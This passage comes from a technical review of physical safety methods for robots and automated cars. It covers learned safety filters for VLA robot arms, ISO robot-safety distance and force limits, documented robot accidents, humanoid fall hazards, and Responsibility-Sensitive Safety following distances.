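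*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) relaxes this assumption by making the corrections earlier. The π0.5 model plans ten actions at a time, covering half a second, and refines each plan from random numbers in ten rounds. After each round, the filter predicts the gripper's path and checks it against the barrier condition. If any point violates the condition, the filter makes the smallest change to the whole plan that removes the violation, and the next round starts from the corrected plan. At 20 cm a second, the gripper can start to steer around an obstacle when it is 10 cm away, whereas AEGIS would wait until it was 2 cm away.

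This method avoided collisions in 82.81% of SafeLIBERO episodes and completed 81.62% of the tasks, compared with 77.85% and 68.13% for AEGIS. The gain was largest on the longest tasks, where the completion rate rose from 43.75% to 76.75%. Episodes took about 14% more steps on average. On one task, the method avoided collisions in only 46% of episodes, compared with 78% for AEGIS. English and colleagues suggest that their simple shapes underestimate the clearance some objects need.

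The comparison favours the new method, which received the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find them in images. English and colleagues chose this setup to test the control method on its own. The result also supports Agarwal's finding about the rest of the arm, because the filters in both studies had exact positions and guarded only the gripper, and both still had collisions in roughly a fifth of episodes.

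### Training the model to collide less

Training can also make the VLA model itself less likely to choose dangerous movements. SafeVLA (Borong Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning with a limit on the expected penalty for unsafe events. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same kind of limit but trains inside a video-prediction network, so the robot can learn without real collisions.

In each round of training, the model proposes 16 sequences of movements from the same starting image. The video network predicts what the cameras would show. A second network scores progress on the task, and a third estimates the probability of contact at every step. Each sequence's contact score is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. Training gives more weight to safety if the average contact score of the 16 sequences exceeds 0.2, and less weight otherwise.

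Like any limit on expected cost, this one allows individual collisions. Suppose the arm presses against the obstacle for 16 steps in 3 of the 16 sequences and never touches it in the other 13. The average cost is 0.19, which is within the limit. The final model's average predicted cost was 0.101, but SafeDojo states that this does not establish that the limit holds in deployment. The predictions can also be wrong, particularly over long sequences, where the video network's errors accumulate.

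SafeDojo and SafeVLA both started from a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained further on collision-free demonstrations. This starting model completed 39.0% of Level I tasks without a collision, compared with 45.0% for SafeVLA and 53.3% for SafeDojo. On Level II, whose scenes were not part of the training, the two were almost equal at 49.5% and 49.6%, compared with 43.4% for the starting model. On a real arm, SafeDojo completed 70% of trials without a collision, in a small number of trials.

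The same experiments tested AEGIS, which made this model perform worse. On Level I, the share of tasks completed without a collision fell from 39.0% to 28.5%, and the share completed at all fell from 52.1% to 32.4%. Of the completed tasks, 88% were free of collisions with the filter, compared with 75% without it. The filter thus seems to have kept the arm away from obstacles but left more tasks unfinished, possibly because this model recovers from corrections less well than π0.5. The developers of a rival method ran these experiments.

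Training and filtering can be combined. A model that has learned to avoid obstacles needs fewer corrections from the filter, and the filter can guard against objects that were not in the training data.

### Filters that learn what counts as a failure

Some failures are hard to describe with distances and ellipsoids. A robot that lifts an open bag of sweets by the wrong end will spill them, for example, but nobody has a simple formula for when a soft bag starts to spill. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter that learns from images where such failures begin.

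First, a network called a world model learns to compress camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and to predict how this list changes with each action. People label recorded images as "spilled" or "not spilled", and a second network learns from these labels to compute a margin that is negative for failures. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then estimates the Hamilton-Jacobi value of each state and action, which is the lowest learned margin still to come if the robot takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. While the robot works, the filter scores up to 7,600 candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds, keeps those that preserve enough of the margin, and picks the one closest to the main controller's choice.

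Earlier filters of this kind only switched between the main controller and a cautious fallback. Nakamura and colleagues found two reasons these filters could not make finer corrections. The safety margin came from a yes-or-no classifier, so it jumped abruptly at the edge of failure and was almost the same for every action before that. The filters were also trained only on the fallback's actions, so their estimates were poor for the main controller's actions. The new method penalises abrupt jumps in the margin and trains on both controllers' actions.

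The researchers tested the filters on a real arm with a learned controller that sometimes grasped the bag badly. Each version had 20 trials from each of three starting positions:

| | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching to a fallback | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| New filter | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Sixty trials without a spill are consistent with a true spill rate of up to about 5%. Nakamura and colleagues state that the learned parts rule out a formal guarantee. The filter may let an unsafe action through if the network overestimates the action's safety. To allow for such errors, they subtract a small constant from the estimated safety values, but they chose the constant themselves, so it does not correspond to a known probability of error.

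### Putting a statistical bound on the error

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, could set such a constant from data. Suppose engineers collect 99 situations, none from the training data, that led to a spill even though the fallback took over. They record the network's safety value for each. A perfect network would give them all negative values, but a real one will classify some of them as safe. The engineers sort the values from lowest to highest and use the 95th as the threshold, and the filter treats every situation at or below it as unsafe.

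If a new situation that will lead to a spill comes from the same source as the 99, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The probability that its value is at or below the threshold, so that the filter recognises the danger, is therefore at least 95%. In general, with n recorded situations and an accepted error rate ε, the threshold is the value at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The calculation works for any network, but an inaccurate one leads to a high threshold and a filter that blocks many harmless actions.

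Engineers could apply the same method to AEGIS by measuring how far real objects stick out of their fitted ellipsoids in many scenes, then enlarging every new ellipsoid by the resulting threshold.

The bound assumes that the new situation is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Moving the robot to a different kitchen, with new objects and different lighting, breaks this assumption. If one situation in ten is of a kind missing from the records, the error rate could rise from 5% to as much as 14.5%. Installing the filter can also break the assumption, because the filter changes the arm's movements and leads the arm into situations that were rare in the recorded data.

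Even when the assumption holds, the bound is an average over all situations. If one object in 20 is clear glass and the depth cameras always misjudge glass, a 95% bound can be correct even though the filter fails for every glass object.

Successive control steps resemble each other, so engineers have to calibrate on whole episodes and score each one by its worst error. To limit missed hazards to one in a million, they would need at least 999,999 recorded episodes, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list of scores. In the sweets example, every one of those episodes would have to end in a spill. Engineers can record a few hundred spills, but they cannot collect that many real examples of a robot crushing someone's hand.

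## Robots that work beside people: collaborative arms and humanoids

The standards for factory robots assign the protection of people to a few simple functions, such as stopping when someone comes close. Engineers show that failures are rare by calculating each function's failure rate from data on its sensors, relays and circuits, not from accident records. The software that plans the robot's movements can be as complicated as its developers like.

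### What ISO 10218 requires

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a new edition in February 2025, the first since 2011. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers what a factory builds with it. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, explains that a "robot application" includes the gripper, the workpiece, the program and the intended use, since even a gentle arm becomes dangerous when it holds a blade. A "robot cell" is an application with safeguards, which can be scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions instead of a fence. Nelson Shea led the expert group that wrote the standard and works for the robot manufacturer Universal Robots.

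A safety function is a function whose failure would raise the risk of injury. According to Nelson Shea, the 2011 edition of Part 1 required only a few, and the new one requires more than 20. Part 2 lists the safety functions of a whole application and gives each a default performance level, a grade from a (lowest) to e (highest) for how rarely the function fails. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reproduces part of that list:

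| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Ends all hazardous movement when a person presses a button | c |
| Protective stop | Ends hazardous movement when a protective device, such as a scanner, detects someone | d |
| Enabling function | Triggers a protective stop when the operator stops holding a switch correctly | d |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the robot at or below 250 mm a second | d |

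The emergency stop can have a lower level because it is a backup that somebody has to reach in time, while people rely on the protective stop without thinking about it. Designers may depart from the defaults if they do a more thorough risk assessment and document it. The previous edition prescribed level d for nearly everything.

Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. Class I is for robots so weak that they pose no significant hazard, and their safety functions usually need only level b. All other robots, the vast majority, are Class II. The American National Standards Institute's summary, *ISO 10218-1:2025*, mentions a test for the maximum force of a Class I arm.

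The new edition also incorporated ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for collaborative robots, which work in the same space as people. IBF Solutions lists three forms of collaboration. In hand-guided control, a person moves the arm by hand. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot keeps its distance or stops. Power and force limiting permits contact but restricts how hard the robot can press or strike.

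Since 7 September 2026, a manufacturer that follows the standard can presume that its robot meets the corresponding requirements of the EU's machinery directive. The United States adopted the standard as R15.06-2025. Nelson Shea expected ISO to withdraw the 2011 edition in spring 2027.

### Keeping a safe distance

Speed and separation monitoring requires the robot to stand still before a person can reach it. ISO/TS 15066 gives the minimum distance as

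S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the reaction time, from when the person comes too close to when the robot starts to brake, and T_s is the time the robot then needs to stop. B is the distance the robot covers while braking. C allows for how far part of the body, such as an outstretched hand, can get past the sensor before the sensor responds. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

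Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards an arm that moves at 1 metre a second. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop:

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot's movement before braking | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot's braking distance | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| Margins (C, Z_d and Z_r) | assumed | 0.10 m |
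| Total | | 0.99 m |

The robot must therefore start a protective stop when the person is about one metre away. The person's movement accounts for almost two thirds of that distance, and a shorter stopping time reduces how far both the person and the arm travel before the arm stops. At half the speed, with the same braking strength, the arm would stop in 0.15 seconds and the required distance would fall to 0.59 metres. Many installations slow the robot as people approach and stop it only if they come closer.

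The margin of 0.10 metres is for a sensor that detects hands. A scanner near the floor detects legs, while the person's arm may already be reaching forward. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855, the standard for positioning such sensors, adds at least 0.85 metres for this, which would bring the total to more than 1.7 metres.

The one-metre distance is the edge of a recoverable set, the states from which the arm can still brake to a stop before the person reaches it. The guarantee fails if the person moves faster than assumed. Someone running at 3 metres a second would reach the arm in the example while it was still moving at almost half a metre a second. Even a perfect system does not rule out contact, since a person can still walk into a stationary arm.

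### Limiting the harm of a contact

Many collaborative arms have no fence and expect people to touch them. Power and force limiting sets a ceiling on the contact. It distinguishes between two situations. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part, such as a hand against a table, and the person cannot pull away. In transient contact, the robot strikes a body part that is free to move back. ISO/TS 15066 set these force limits, among others:

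| Body region | Clamped | Free to move away |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | no limit given |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | no limit given |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N |

A force of 140 newtons is roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. Designers have to prevent head contact wherever that is reasonably practicable, even though no figures are given for the head.

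Pressure has separate limits, because the same force does more damage through an edge than through a flat surface. For the back of the hand, the limit is about 200 newtons per square centimetre. A clamping force of 140 newtons is within that limit when spread over one square centimetre, but over half a square centimetre the pressure is 280, which is too high.

For transient contact, the specification derives a maximum speed from the force limit. It treats the body part as a mass on a spring:

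v = F/√(μk), with μ = 1/(1/m_person + 1/m_robot)

F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, and the two masses are the effective masses of the body part and the arm. For the chest, the specification uses a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, so an arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms may strike it at up to 0.63 metres a second. For a free hand, with a mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, the same arm's limit is about 1.4 metres a second. The designer therefore has to know which body parts can be in the arm's path.

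The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz in Germany. Researchers pressed a metal tip 1.4 centimetres square against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and increased the force until each person first reported pain. The force limits come from a separate review of 188 publications and are meant to allow no injury worse than a minor one such as a bruise.

These data have several weaknesses. The specification set each pressure limit at the 75th percentile of the measured pain thresholds, so about three quarters of the subjects would have felt pain at the limit. The subjects were healthy adult volunteers, who do not represent older workers or people with thin skin or brittle bones, and certainly not children, whom a robot might meet outside a factory. The researchers measured slowly increasing pressure, and the limits for sudden blows are twice as high, a factor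 that comes from other studies. According to the specification, a different test device could give different results. Pain is also only a stand-in for injury, although a cautious one, because people usually feel pain well before tissue is damaged.

This method allows collisions but tries to limit any injury to one that heals, such as a bruise, whereas speed and separation monitoring tries to prevent the collision. For a blunt, slow arm, the method can rule out irreversible injury entirely, but only if the force stays within the limit and the contact is of the kind the designer expected. For example, a person who falls against a gripper holding a screwdriver can lose an eye at a force far below 140 newtons.

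### Failures per hour

All of these functions run on hardware that can break. ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related control systems of machines, defines the performance levels by the average rate of dangerous failures, which are failures that leave the function unable to protect anyone:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At most one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours |
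| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 330,000 hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |

The safety integrity levels (SIL) of a related standard, IEC 61508, use similar ranges, and SIL 2 covers the same range as level d.

A dangerous failure harms someone only if a person needs the function before anyone notices the fault, but a large fleet can still have many such failures. Factories worldwide installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. If each ran for 2,000 hours a year and had one protective stop at level d, between about 100 and 1,100 of those stops would fail dangerously each year.

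Level d usually requires redundancy. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required a category 3 structure, in which no single fault may disable the safety function. In practice, this means two separate channels that check each other and can each stop the robot. A channel that fails dangerously once in 50,000 hours reaches only level a on its own. If two such channels failed independently and checked each other every hour, both would fail in the same hour about four times in ten billion hours.

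But some causes, such as overheating, a voltage spike or a shared design error, disable both channels at once. If 2% of failures have such a cause, the pair fails about four times in ten million hours. That rate meets level d but is only 50 times lower than a single channel's. Frequent checks are just as important. If the channels checked each other only once a year while the robot ran continuously, the rate would exceed three failures per million hours, and the pair would drop to level b.

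These rates cover parts that wear out or break at random, not systematic errors such as a scanner mounted in the wrong place, a distance calculated for a slower robot, or a task program that somebody changed after the risk assessment. ISO 13849 addresses systematic errors by prescribing how engineers must design and check the system, without calculating a rate for them.

### A certified stop, an uncertified planner

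When a person walks into a monitored area, the scanner sends a signal through both channels to a safety controller, which triggers the brakes or removes power from the motors. The arm's path planner is not part of this chain, so, as in the Simplex architecture, engineers can change it freely as long as the new behaviour stays within the speeds, loads and stopping times in the risk assessment.

In principle, a VLA model could therefore control an arm in a certified cell. A safety-rated speed limit would hold for any movement the model commanded, and a protective stop would interrupt it. But these functions would not stop the arm from knocking over a glass or gripping a bottle too hard, which the learned filters on robot arms are meant to prevent. The standard achieves its low failure rates because the safety function only has to detect that something is within a certain distance or that a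 joint is moving too fast.

### How robots have injured people

The documented injuries mostly involve conventional industrial robots, often during repair or adjustment. Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, which mainly resulted in finger amputations or fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which mainly resulted in leg fractures. Larry Layne, a US government researcher, had earlier counted 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017, according to Safety+Health's *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges*. In 78% of them, a robot struck the worker, often during maintenance.

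*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, more than 95% of them in manufacturing. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020*, 75.7% of claims involved arms for collaborative applications in a shared workspace. This does not show that such arms are more dangerous, because the claims include minor injuries, and about a fifth resulted from overexertion and similar strains. These counts do not include the hours people spent near robots, so they cannot be used to calculate an injury rate to compare with the performance levels.

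Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) describes three early deaths. In 1979, at a Ford plant in Michigan, Robert Williams climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts because the inventory system had a fault, and a transfer vehicle that was still running crushed him. In 1981, the Japanese maintenance worker Kenji Urada jumped over a fence instead of opening its gate, which would have cut the robot's power. His colleagues did not know how to switch the robot off. In 1984, an American worker with one week of robot training went around an interlocked gate to clean up scrap metal. He apparently thought the area behind the robot was safe, and it pinned him against a steel post.

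Interlocks also fail to protect people who are already inside, because a closed door is normally the control system's signal that the cell is empty. In February 2019, a worker who was troubleshooting a laser entered the machine and closed the interlocked door behind him. The arm ruptured his intestines, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, which draws on an OSHA record. In 2018, another worker adjusted a sensor and asked for a restart so that he could watch the robots. After two normal cycles, he stepped into one robot's area during the third, and the robot came down on his head, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*.

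The same kind of error may have caused a death in September 2026 at a food factory in Goseong, South Korea. Police believe two workers went under a stopped packing robot to inspect it, and one came out and restarted it, believing the other had left too, according to 서울신문's *[속보] 로봇에 압착된 40대 작업자 끝내 숨져… 식품 제조공장서 점검 중 사고* (2026). The company also says staff restarted the machine without noticing the man inside, as 이 (2026) reports in *고성 오뚜기 관계사 공장서 노동자 끼임 사망 사고…경찰 등 조사*. He died four days later, and the authorities are still investigating.

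Ronald Adams died at a Stellantis engine plant in Michigan in April 2025. A lawsuit over his death alleges that somebody had used a special key to bypass a safety mechanism so that he could work on a machine while the robot arm beside it was not in a safe mode. According to Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, which retells an American newspaper's report, the machine's supplier blames Stellantis for not following safe procedures. No court has decided who is right.

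Most of these accounts concern a stop that somebody bypassed or ended too soon, which better relays would not have prevented. A stopped robot is in a safe state only while it stays stopped, so the restart needs protection too. Factories can give each person entering the cell a padlock or key without which the robot cannot start, or install a sensor that detects people inside. IBF Solutions lists start interlocks, restart interlocks and resets among the subjects that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 changed.

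### When the emergency stop makes the robot fall

Cutting the power is a sound fallback for an arm bolted to the floor, because its brakes then hold it in place. A two-legged humanoid needs its motors to stay balanced, so it can fall when the power is cut. Locking all of its joints does not necessarily make it safe either, since the locked pose may be unstable, as Prather and Keller (2025) point out in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE.

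The average humanoid in their survey is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms. If such a robot toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres a second, and the fall would release about 530 joules, compared with about 1.6 joules for the permitted blow to the chest in the earlier example. A person would not absorb all of that energy, but the difference is so large that force limits for arms offer no protection. If a protective stop can topple the robot towards the person, the required distance between them also grows from 1 metre to about 2.6 metres.

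A category 0 stop cuts power to a machine's motors at once, while a category 1 stop keeps them powered until the machine has come to rest and then cuts the power. In 2025 the American company Agility Robotics gave its humanoid Digit a category 1 stop. When someone presses the emergency button, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Digit's safety controller supports functions at performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*.

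That rating does not automatically extend to the whole stop, which depends on the sensors, motion model and software that keep the robot upright. With a fixed arm, the complicated software could stay outside the safety function. Prather and Keller argue that hourly failure rates are poorly suited to balance. Whether a humanoid recovers from a stumble depends on its pose, the floor and the push, and it can fall while every component works correctly. They suggest measuring how often a behaviour succeeds under stated conditions, and analysing shortcomings that occur without a fault, as the car industry does. When they wrote, no standard test existed for a balance function.

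The usual rule that a stop must not create new hazards is also hard to meet, because a robot that takes a quick step to keep its balance may tread on someone's foot or swing an arm into a bystander.

### A standard in preparation

No published ISO standard covers these dangers. According to the proposal for a new one, summarised in MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and the standard for personal care robots does not apply to factories. Prather and Keller found one American standard for mobile robots, R15.08-1, whose scope could include legged machines, but it addresses only tipping caused by a heavy or badly placed load.

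ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition includes two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots. The standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover a humanoid in a home or a shop. It also would not cover a robot whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A planned second part will cover how companies install and use the robots.

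By June 2026 the project had reached the committee draft stage, in which ISO's robotics committee reviews a draft before a wider vote and final approval. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade body, put the target date at around May 2028, and ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that she named falls after a loss of power as one of the new hazards to address. More than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part. Novanta, a supplier whose staff belong to the working group, writes in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the group wants to specify the required outcome and let manufacturers choose the method. Since the draft's requirements could still change, no manufacturer can yet claim to comply with the finished standard.

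ISO has published a test method for legged locomotion as part 5 of its series on the performance of service robots. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* describes tests on stairs, slopes and obstacles that allow buyers to compare how well robots walk. The method is not a safety standard, since a robot could climb every staircase in the test and still fall on a person when its battery fails. But such tests could supply evidence that a safety standard needs, because a robot that stumbles less often has fewer chances to hurt someone.

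### Barriers, crouching and controlled collapse

For now, humanoids are mainly kept apart from people for safety. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an Agility representative describes roughly waist-high barriers that keep people away from the robots. Digit robots at one car-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage, according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. Behind barriers, humanoids lose their supposed advantage of being able to work in places built for people.

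The next goal is what Melonee Wise, Agility's product chief in 2025, called cooperative safety, in which a robot and a person can share a space but do not touch the same objects at the same time. She told Tech Briefs that no humanoid had yet achieved it. In September 2026, Agility presented Digit 5, which monitors its surroundings for people and moves aside, stops or sits down when it detects someone. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner.

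A low posture shortens any fall and may be stable without power, which would give the robot a safe state that it lacks while standing. But if the robot takes two seconds to lower itself, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 3.2 metres in that time, so the robot has to detect people from farther away than that, including those behind a shelf. Agility says that Digit 5 detects people with its own AI algorithms. The protection therefore depends partly on a learned component, which needs a different kind of evidence than a relay does.

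Neura Robotics, a German company, plans for what happens after its robot loses its balance. Its founder says that when a joint of the 80-kilogram robot stops responding, the robot first tries to recover and otherwise collapses onto itself like an imploding building. That should keep the fall within a smaller area, but it would not help someone holding on to the robot. Other companies avoid the problem with a heavy wheeled base, but their robots can't handle stairs or rough ground.

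Manufacturers told Mint that they knew of no case in which a humanoid had seriously injured or killed anyone, but this is weak evidence of safety because few humanoids have worked near people. Buyers worldwide acquired only about 7,000 for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to The Straits Times, and many of those went to research institutions or collected training data. Even if all 7,000 had worked among people for 500 hours each without seriously injuring anyone, the true rate could still be as high as one serious injury per 1.2 million hours or so. Most have worked far fewer hours near people, and some of those hours were behind a barrier.

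## A provable following distance for cars: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules with a mathematical proof that cars never collide if they all obey them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance and self-driving company Mobileye, proposed the rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their best-known rule sets a following distance. It resembles the separation distance between a factory robot and a person, but it can be shorter than the rear car's full stopping distance because the car in front also needs some distance to stop.

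Responsibility-Sensitive Safety was meant as an alternative to proving safety by counting miles. Its designers estimated that human driving causes about one fatal crash per million hours, and that society would expect a machine to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that rate would take around 30 billion miles of test driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

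### Deriving the distance

Suppose one car follows another on a single lane, and the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates until it reacts, and then brakes no harder than it has to. The smallest safe gap is the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car's guaranteed minimum braking is b, and the front car's assumed maximum braking is B. If the formula gives a negative value, the required gap is zero.

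With both cars at 20 metres a second (72 km/h), a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, guaranteed braking of 4 and front braking of 8, the calculation is:

| Part of the movement | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car at its original speed while reacting | 20 × 0.5 | 10.0 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating | ½ × 3 × 0.5² | 0.4 m |
| Rear car braking from 21.5 m/s | 21.5² / (2 × 4) | 57.8 m |
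| Front car braking (subtracted) | 20² / (2 × 8) | −25.0 m |
| Required gap | | 43.2 m |

If the rear car guarantees braking of 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², its braking distance falls to 38.5 metres and the required gap to 23.9 metres.

Comparing the stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder. Once the two cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The cars are therefore closest either at the start or at the end.

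This argument requires B to be greater than b. If engineers set a low B for a heavy lorry in front, the vehicles may come closest while both are moving. Suppose a car at 25 metres per second follows a lorry at 20. The lorry starts braking at 4 metres per second squared, and the car holds its speed for half a second before braking at 8. Comparing stopping points gives a required gap of 1.6 metres, but the car needs 9.1 metres to avoid hitting the lorry before either stops. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, use a second formula for this case.

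### Choosing the numbers

The proof holds for any values with B greater than b, but safety on the road depends on how realistic those values are. If the front car in the first example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops five metres earlier than expected, and the rear car may hit it at about 23 km/h. If the rear car keeps the 23.9-metre gap but can brake at only 4 m/s² because its tyres are worn, it may hit the front car at about 45 km/h.

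Cautious values take up road space. The table shows the effect at 20 metres a second if every car is 4.5 metres long and keeps exactly the required gap:

| Guaranteed braking | Expected braking of the front car | Gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 23.9 m | 2,500 |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43.2 m | 1,500 |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 48.2 m | 1,400 |
| 4 m/s² | unlimited | 68.2 m | 1,000 |

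The last row assumes the front car can stop instantly, an assumption Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject because it would not allow normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the parameter values, which could differ between robotic and human-driven cars and between dry and icy roads. A company that chose its own values could shorten its cars' following distances and still claim that they satisfied the theorem.

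### Rules for the side, the junction and the blind corner

The other rules also start from a worst case. For cars side by side, RSS assumes that both accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake sideways, and it requires them to end up at least a small distance μ apart. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, sideways acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared and sideways braking of 1 metre per second squared, two cars driving straight ahead need 19 centimetres plus μ between them. If one is drifting towards the other at half a metre per second, they need 69 centimetres plus μ.

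A situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. When a car gets too close to the one ahead, it may keep accelerating within the limit a during the response time, but must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. The front car must brake no harder than B. When two cars side by side drift too close to each other, both must stop moving sideways. This rule covers reckless cut-ins, because a driver who moves over directly in front of another car makes the sideways distance unsafe and must stop moving over.

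If the other driver does not respond properly, a car must brake or swerve to avoid the crash, as long as it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else.

At junctions, the car without priority must be able to stop before it enters the other car's path. A driver with priority still may not ignore someone already in the way. For example, if a car is stuck in the junction after its light has turned red, a driver approaching on green from a safe distance must brake.

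RSS lets a driver assume that hidden vehicles stay within a maximum speed, which depends on the place and on who has priority. The car must approach slowly enough to be safe if a hidden vehicle is travelling at up to that speed. Without this assumption, a car could never leave a side street, because a vehicle hidden behind the corner could be arriving at any speed.

Pedestrians get their own values, a response time of 0.5 seconds and acceleration and braking of 2 metres per second squared. With these, a person standing on a residential street could move 50 centimetres before stopping, so cars must be able to stay out of a circle of that radius around the person. For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a distance of roughly 15 metres, but putting the same values into their formula for cars gives only about 5 metres.

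### Why cars that obey do not collide

The proof treats each pair of cars separately and starts from a safe situation. Before the two cars can collide, both distances must become unsafe, so there is a first dangerous moment, and the situation just before it was safe. By the definition of a safe distance, the required responses then prevent a collision until the situation is safe again or the cars are no longer approaching each other. The same reasoning applies to every later dangerous moment of the journey. In control theory terms, the rules keep the cars in a recoverable set.

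Each neighbouring vehicle limits how the car may move, and obeying the strictest limits satisfies them all. This works because the basic duties require only braking, lengthwise or sideways. If a driver also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, that duty could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the proof to hidden road users. If everyone obeys the rules, cars hidden from each other behave as if they could see each other, and no collisions happen.

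### What "never cause a crash" leaves out

When some road users break the rules, RSS guarantees only that the car will never cause a crash, where causing one means failing to give the required response. A car surrounded by others in the middle lane of a motorway cannot prevent one of them from swerving into it, so the only sure protection would be not to drive.

Some of the excluded crashes would kill people outside the car. A car may approach a crossing at normal speed when pedestrians have a red light, and it is not responsible for the collision if one steps out when the car is too close to stop. It may also assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle will not run into the road, so a child who does could die even though the car broke no rule.

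Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a crash in which neither car is responsible. A car follows another at a safe distance on a motorway. The front car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the following car hits the stationary vehicle. At 30 metres a second, braking at 10 metres per second squared, the following car would need 45 metres to stop, and drivers often leave a shorter gap. RSS permits this because the following driver may assume that the driver in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead.

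The rules also assume that the car's sensing is accurate and that its hardware and software work. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address sensing separately, by having at least two independent subsystems detect every object. As with the paired safety channels of a factory robot, this helps much less when a single cause, such as fog, affects more than one of them.

### IEEE 2846: stating the assumptions

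The industry standard IEEE 2846-2022, published in April 2022, defines a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users in a set of driving scenarios. Anyone who develops a safety model for automated driving must take these into account. In RSS, the assumed limit on how hard the front car can brake is one such assumption. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), a set of slides, uses the example of whether a car should expect people to jump sideways into the road at a moment's notice.

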